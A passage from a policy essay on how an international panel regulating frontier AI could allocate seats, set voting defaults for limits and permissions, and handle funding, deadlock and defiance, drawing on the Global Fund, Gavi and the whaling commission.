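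The commission has also dealt with permissions that expire. Governments used to need a three-quarters vote to renew the whaling quotas of Indigenous hunters in Alaska, Greenland and elsewhere. Japan once organised the refusal of the American quota, according to *2018* (2018) by the Animal Welfare Institute, which campaigns against commercial whaling. In 2018 the four governments concerned combined their requests and won a limited automatic renewal every six years, with safeguards for whale stocks.

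The founders of an AI panel would have to choose its defaults deliberately, as the Global Fund did when it made refusals of funding harder to overturn than payments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. If governments turned that principle into law, the default would be to refuse permission. Developer states would presumably want permission to be the default, and nobody could outvote them while the founding agreement was under negotiation.

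One compromise between the two could be to make the developer of a model that crossed a capability threshold wait ninety days, then let it go ahead unless the panel decided otherwise. This would guarantee other states a hearing, but the default would still favour the developer. States without frontier AI would do better to get an initial limit into the founding agreement, so that the panel would not have to pass the first one.

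### Three motions on a panel of twenty

An illustrative panel would have two halves, like the Global Fund's board. On the developer side, the United States and China would have three seats each, other governments that host frontier developers would share two, and companies would have two. The other side would have seven seats for groups of non-developing states and three for civil society and affected people. Everyone would attend, and a motion would need seven votes on each side.

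| Motion | If it fails | Who would have reason to stop it | Votes they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a first limit | There is still no limit | Developer side | 4 of its 10 |
| Loosen an existing limit | The old limit stays | Non-developing states and civil society | 4 of their 10 |
| Renew a permission that otherwise lapses | The permission ends | Opponents on either side | 4 of either 10 |

The United States would need only one ally to block a first limit, compared with three at the Global Fund, and that ally could be an American company. China would be in the same position. It would be hard to give these two states smaller shares, because too few other governments have frontier developers to fill the remaining seats. The panel would therefore come close to giving the United States and China each a veto on new limits. This is hard to defend as fair, but a limit that Washington rejected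 would probably not restrain American companies anyway.

Now suppose that the panel has a limit of 1 in a million and developer states want to raise it to 1 in 100,000. All ten developer-side members vote in favour, as do six members on the other side, but the motion fails because six votes on that side are not enough. Four regional members could block the change by themselves, as could one regional member with the three civil society members. States without frontier AI would therefore have as much power over loosening a limit as developer states have over setting the first one.

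The third motion concerns models that the panel has allowed for two years. Four members of the non-developing side could end the permission, so they could ask for fuller test results, for example, in return for renewing it. Their threat to end it would be weaker if hospitals in their own countries relied on the models.

Four developer-side votes could also end the permission, and the developer side might split on this motion. If the permission covered a single American model, China's three members and one ally could take that model off the market. The United States would be unlikely to join a panel that allowed this. The panel could avoid the problem by permitting all models with certain abilities, so that a state that blocked renewal would also block its own companies' models. Alternatively, permissions could renew automatically for models with no serious incidents, much as the whaling quotas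 do.

### The same motions in one chamber of 27

A second illustrative panel follows the model of Gavi's board. Governments of states without frontier AI have five of the 27 seats, governments of states with it have five, and unaffiliated individuals have nine. Companies have two seats, and civil society, researchers and international organisations share the other six. If everyone votes, a motion needs 18 votes to pass, so ten can block it.

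The table gives the votes that non-developing governments would need from other members, assuming that they all agreed among themselves.

| What they want | Panel of twenty | Chamber of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| To pass a first limit | 7 from the developer side | 13 |
| To stop a limit being loosened | none | 5 |
| To stop a permission being renewed | none | 5 |

A first limit is more likely to pass in the single chamber, where the other twenty members could adopt it even if the five developer governments and two companies all opposed it. But those five governments are the only ones that could readily enforce it on the developers.

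Non-developing governments would have much less protection against a looser limit, because the other 22 members could outvote them. If each of those 22 independently had a one in five chance of opposing the change, the five governments would find the five allies they need about 46 per cent of the time. On the panel of twenty, four regional members who opposed the change could always block it.

The same five allies could help them end a permission. But to keep a useful model available, they would need thirteen other votes to renew its permission. The default helps whichever side can gather ten votes, and the nine unaffiliated members would be only one vote short on their own. The choice of those nine people could therefore matter more than the five government seats. A panel meant to protect non-developing states should have two halves, even though that would make it harder to agree on anything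 new.

### Which states should share a seat

Grouping states by region is easiest, because many regions already have organisations that could choose and brief a representative. *Voice and Access in AI* recommends strengthening regional bodies to amplify the voices of countries outside the AI frontier. But states in the same region can want opposite things. A seat for Latin America and the Caribbean would represent both Barbados, which wants to help write common rules, and Argentina, whose president promised the UN in September not to regulate pre-emptively.

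Grouping states by income would bring together governments with similar means to test models or respond to a disaster. It would also help poor states that others have left out. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a UN count in which only seven of 193 member states took part in all seven main AI governance initiatives, and 118 took part in none. But a poor island and a poor landlocked country on different continents may share no office, language or habit of working together.

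Exposure to harm is in principle the best basis for dividing seats, because people who bear more of a risk should have more say over it. But nobody can measure exposure well, and it varies with the danger. An engineered epidemic would be worst where hospitals are weak, whereas a cyberattack might do the most damage in a rich country that runs most of its services online. Advocates of a third African seat on the Global Fund board could cite deaths that had already happened. An AI panel would have to divide its seats according to forecasts, and each government would favour the forecast that gave it the most votes.

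A state's place in the supply chain is easier to observe. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. At the UN, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. States like these could make a limit harder to ignore by restricting what they sell. But seats allocated on this basis would go to states that already have leverage, and Malawi would probably not get one.

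Regional groups seem the best choice for most of the seven seats, mainly because a constituency has to do a lot of work between meetings. Two seats could go to groups of states in similar circumstances, regardless of region, perhaps small island states and the poorest countries. The supply chain is a better guide to which states the panel needs as enforcement partners than to which states it should represent.

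### India, the Netherlands, Kenya and China

India would start among the states without frontier AI, but it might not stay there for long. Its foreign minister told the UN that each nation has a right to develop its own models. India might therefore oppose a strict limit that would bind its future companies. Bangladesh, which would probably share its seat, worries more about access to technology. A South Asian representative would need a clear rule for settling such differences. Without one, India's view would probably prevail, because it is so much larger than its neighbours.

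The Netherlands has no frontier developer either, though its chipmaking-equipment industry profits when developers expand. It signed the September appeal and the Paris Declaration, and it has a vote on the European Union's legal thresholds. The panel could reasonably give it a share of one European seat, but it should not get a supply-chain seat as well, since it would then be represented twice while most African countries shared two votes.

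Kenya is the easiest of the four to place. It has no frontier developer, its president signed the appeal, and it belongs to an international network of AI safety institutes. Even so, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) proposes a core group of states whose criteria would admit China, India and the Netherlands but not Kenya. Regional constituencies would correct that exclusion. Kenya's experts could also help neighbours that have no safety institute, although those neighbours may not want Kenya to always hold the seat.

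China belongs on the developer side, whatever its income. If it sat with other developing countries, it would use a vote meant to check developers while its own companies built frontier models. China might object, because it presents itself as a partner of poorer countries on AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) compares fifteen AI governance initiatives and finds that the organisation China is creating leans towards sovereignty and development, as the strategies of the Global South do. China could still support those countries' requests from the developer side. The Global Fund let China and Brazil remain in the recipient half after their circumstances changed, and an AI panel should not repeat that.

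### When a state gains a frontier developer

If India gained a frontier company but kept sharing a South Asian seat, that seat's representative might begin to vote for looser limits. One such change would do little harm, because developers need seven votes from the other side. If four seats changed in this way, developers would need only three more.

The panel could review every state's place at a fixed interval, as donors at the Global Fund can review their seats every three years. It would need a test that outsiders could check, such as the computing power used to train a company's largest model. A state that passed the test would move to the developer side and share one of that side's two seats for other governments, so each side would still have ten votes. A state whose last frontier developer closed or fell behind would move back.

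The test for whether a state counts as a developer should cover where a company trains and controls its models, as well as where it is registered. Otherwise a company could register in a small state and gain a friendly government among the states without frontier AI. A government reclassified as a developer would lose some influence, since it would leave a group that could defend a strict limit and join one dominated by the United States and China. It should probably have a year or two to prepare for the move, but no right to refuse it.

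### Companies, scientists and affected people

Companies know the models best and would have to carry out the panel's decisions, so they should at least have a voice. Giving them votes is more doubtful, because they would be voting on their own limits. Removing only their two votes would leave eight members on the developer side, any three of whom could block a motion, so the United States and China, with three seats each, would each have a veto without an ally. If the companies lost their votes, the two states should therefore give up one seat each. Any three of the remaining six members could then block a motion, so each state would again need an ally.

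Scientists should have a separate body instead of seats on the panel. At the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-seabed mining, many questions go to two organs, one that proposes and one that decides (Wolfrum, 1995). For an AI panel, the scientists' body could estimate the risk and propose a capability threshold, which the panel's members could accept or send back. Similarly, independent experts review grant applications to the Global Fund before its board approves them.

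The members should not be able to rewrite the estimate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested letting an advisory council amend a scientific report by a two-thirds vote, to encourage political support. That may be tolerable for a report that only informs governments, but on a panel that sets limits, it would let members disguise a political choice as a finding about the evidence.

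*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* includes affected members of the public among those who should help define acceptable risk, but they are hard to identify in advance. People living with HIV know who they are and have organised for decades, whereas nobody knows who would die in an epidemic that has not happened. Health workers would be a reasonable substitute, since they would face an epidemic first. The three seats could go to an NGO from a developer state, an NGO from elsewhere, and an international organisation of nurses or doctors. An outside body should review how the members were chosen, as the International Labour Organization's conference can do for its delegates.

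### Paying for shared seats

A shared seat on an AI panel would need more support than one at the Global Fund, because members would have little experience of their own. Each constituency would need at least two people who could read a technical evaluation and explain it to twenty governments, along with money for translation and meetings. A budget of $1 million a year per seat would be ten times the most the Global Fund offered a constituency in 2014, but seven seats would still cost only $7 million a year. Some test results would have to stay secret because they could help an attacker, so each constituency would also need an adviser with clearance to read them.

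The panel's funding should not depend on the goodwill of one state or company. Ooms and Hammonds describe a better arrangement at the World Bank, whose fund for the poorest countries asks richer members to contribute roughly in proportion to the size of their economies. Members have largely kept to those shares over several rounds. The panel could use a similar formula, or charge developers a fee for each model it reviews.

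Poor states should not lose their votes for failing to pay their contributions. At the International Whaling Commission's 2018 meeting, 16 of the 89 member states could not vote because they were behind on theirs. On a panel with shared seats, such a rule could take away a whole region's vote over one country's debt, or leave the other countries to pay it.

### Deadlock, delay, bought votes and defiance

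A panel with two vetoes could deadlock. Members of the whaling commission, for example, have argued over the same proposals for decades. Deadlock is acceptable if the rule that stays in force is acceptable. Whaling ships were catching nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s, and the ban has survived partly because its opponents cannot assemble the three-quarters of votes needed to lift it. Deadlock is a bigger problem for AI, because a threshold that suits today's models may be far too strict or too loose in two years. Limits should therefore expire after a few years, with the old limit staying in force for a short, fixed period while members negotiate.

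Speed is a more practical problem. The health funds' boards hold a few meetings a year, while Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy in six months. The panel's members could choose the threshold and let staff and scientists judge whether a particular model had crossed it. Under Gavi's statutes, committees may likewise take many decisions, but only the full board may change the list of eligible countries or approve the long-term strategy. In an emergency, the panel's chair and vice-chair could order a short halt that would end unless the members confirmed it. These arrangements would make the panel faster but would also give its staff a good deal of power, as has happened at the Global Fund.

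Shared seats could also make votes cheaper to buy. In an assembly of all 193 UN members with a two-thirds rule, a state that wanted a looser limit would need 129 votes. On the panel of twenty, it would need seven votes from the other side, which it might seek by offering aid or trade deals to the governments holding those seats. The defence is to publish every vote and require representatives to consult their constituencies in writing, so that the nineteen other governments in a constituency could see how their member had voted. A developer state would also have to win over all seven regions if the three civil society members refused.

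A poor state could legitimately accept a slightly higher risk in return for cheap access to medical AI, because it would be weighing the technology's benefits against its risks. Trading its vote for a new port would be harder to justify, because the port's benefits are unrelated to AI.

The most serious objection is that powerful states would ignore the panel. In his speech to the General Assembly, President Trump rejected international control over AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also called concerns about AI risk a "hoax", as Reuters reported in Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Even a state that joined could later withdraw, as Japan did from the whaling commission in 2019.

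International rules can work even if some states refuse them. New health regulations from the World Health Organization bind every member that does not explicitly reject them, and Ooms and Hammonds note that no member rejected the 2005 version. The whaling convention let Norway exempt itself from the ban by objecting, and by 2018 only Norway, Iceland and Japan still counted as whaling nations. But the health regulations threatened no member's leading industry, and a single exempt state with frontier AI could create most of the danger the panel was meant to limit.

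The best reply is that other governments can pressure the companies directly. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Paris Declaration, whose signatories promised to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Governments that accepted the panel's limit could recognise it as such a standard and stop buying from companies that broke it, even if Washington had rejected it. The promise is not legally binding, so it would influence the companies only in markets they were unwilling to lose. The European Union is probably one of these, but Kenya would need many other countries to act with it.
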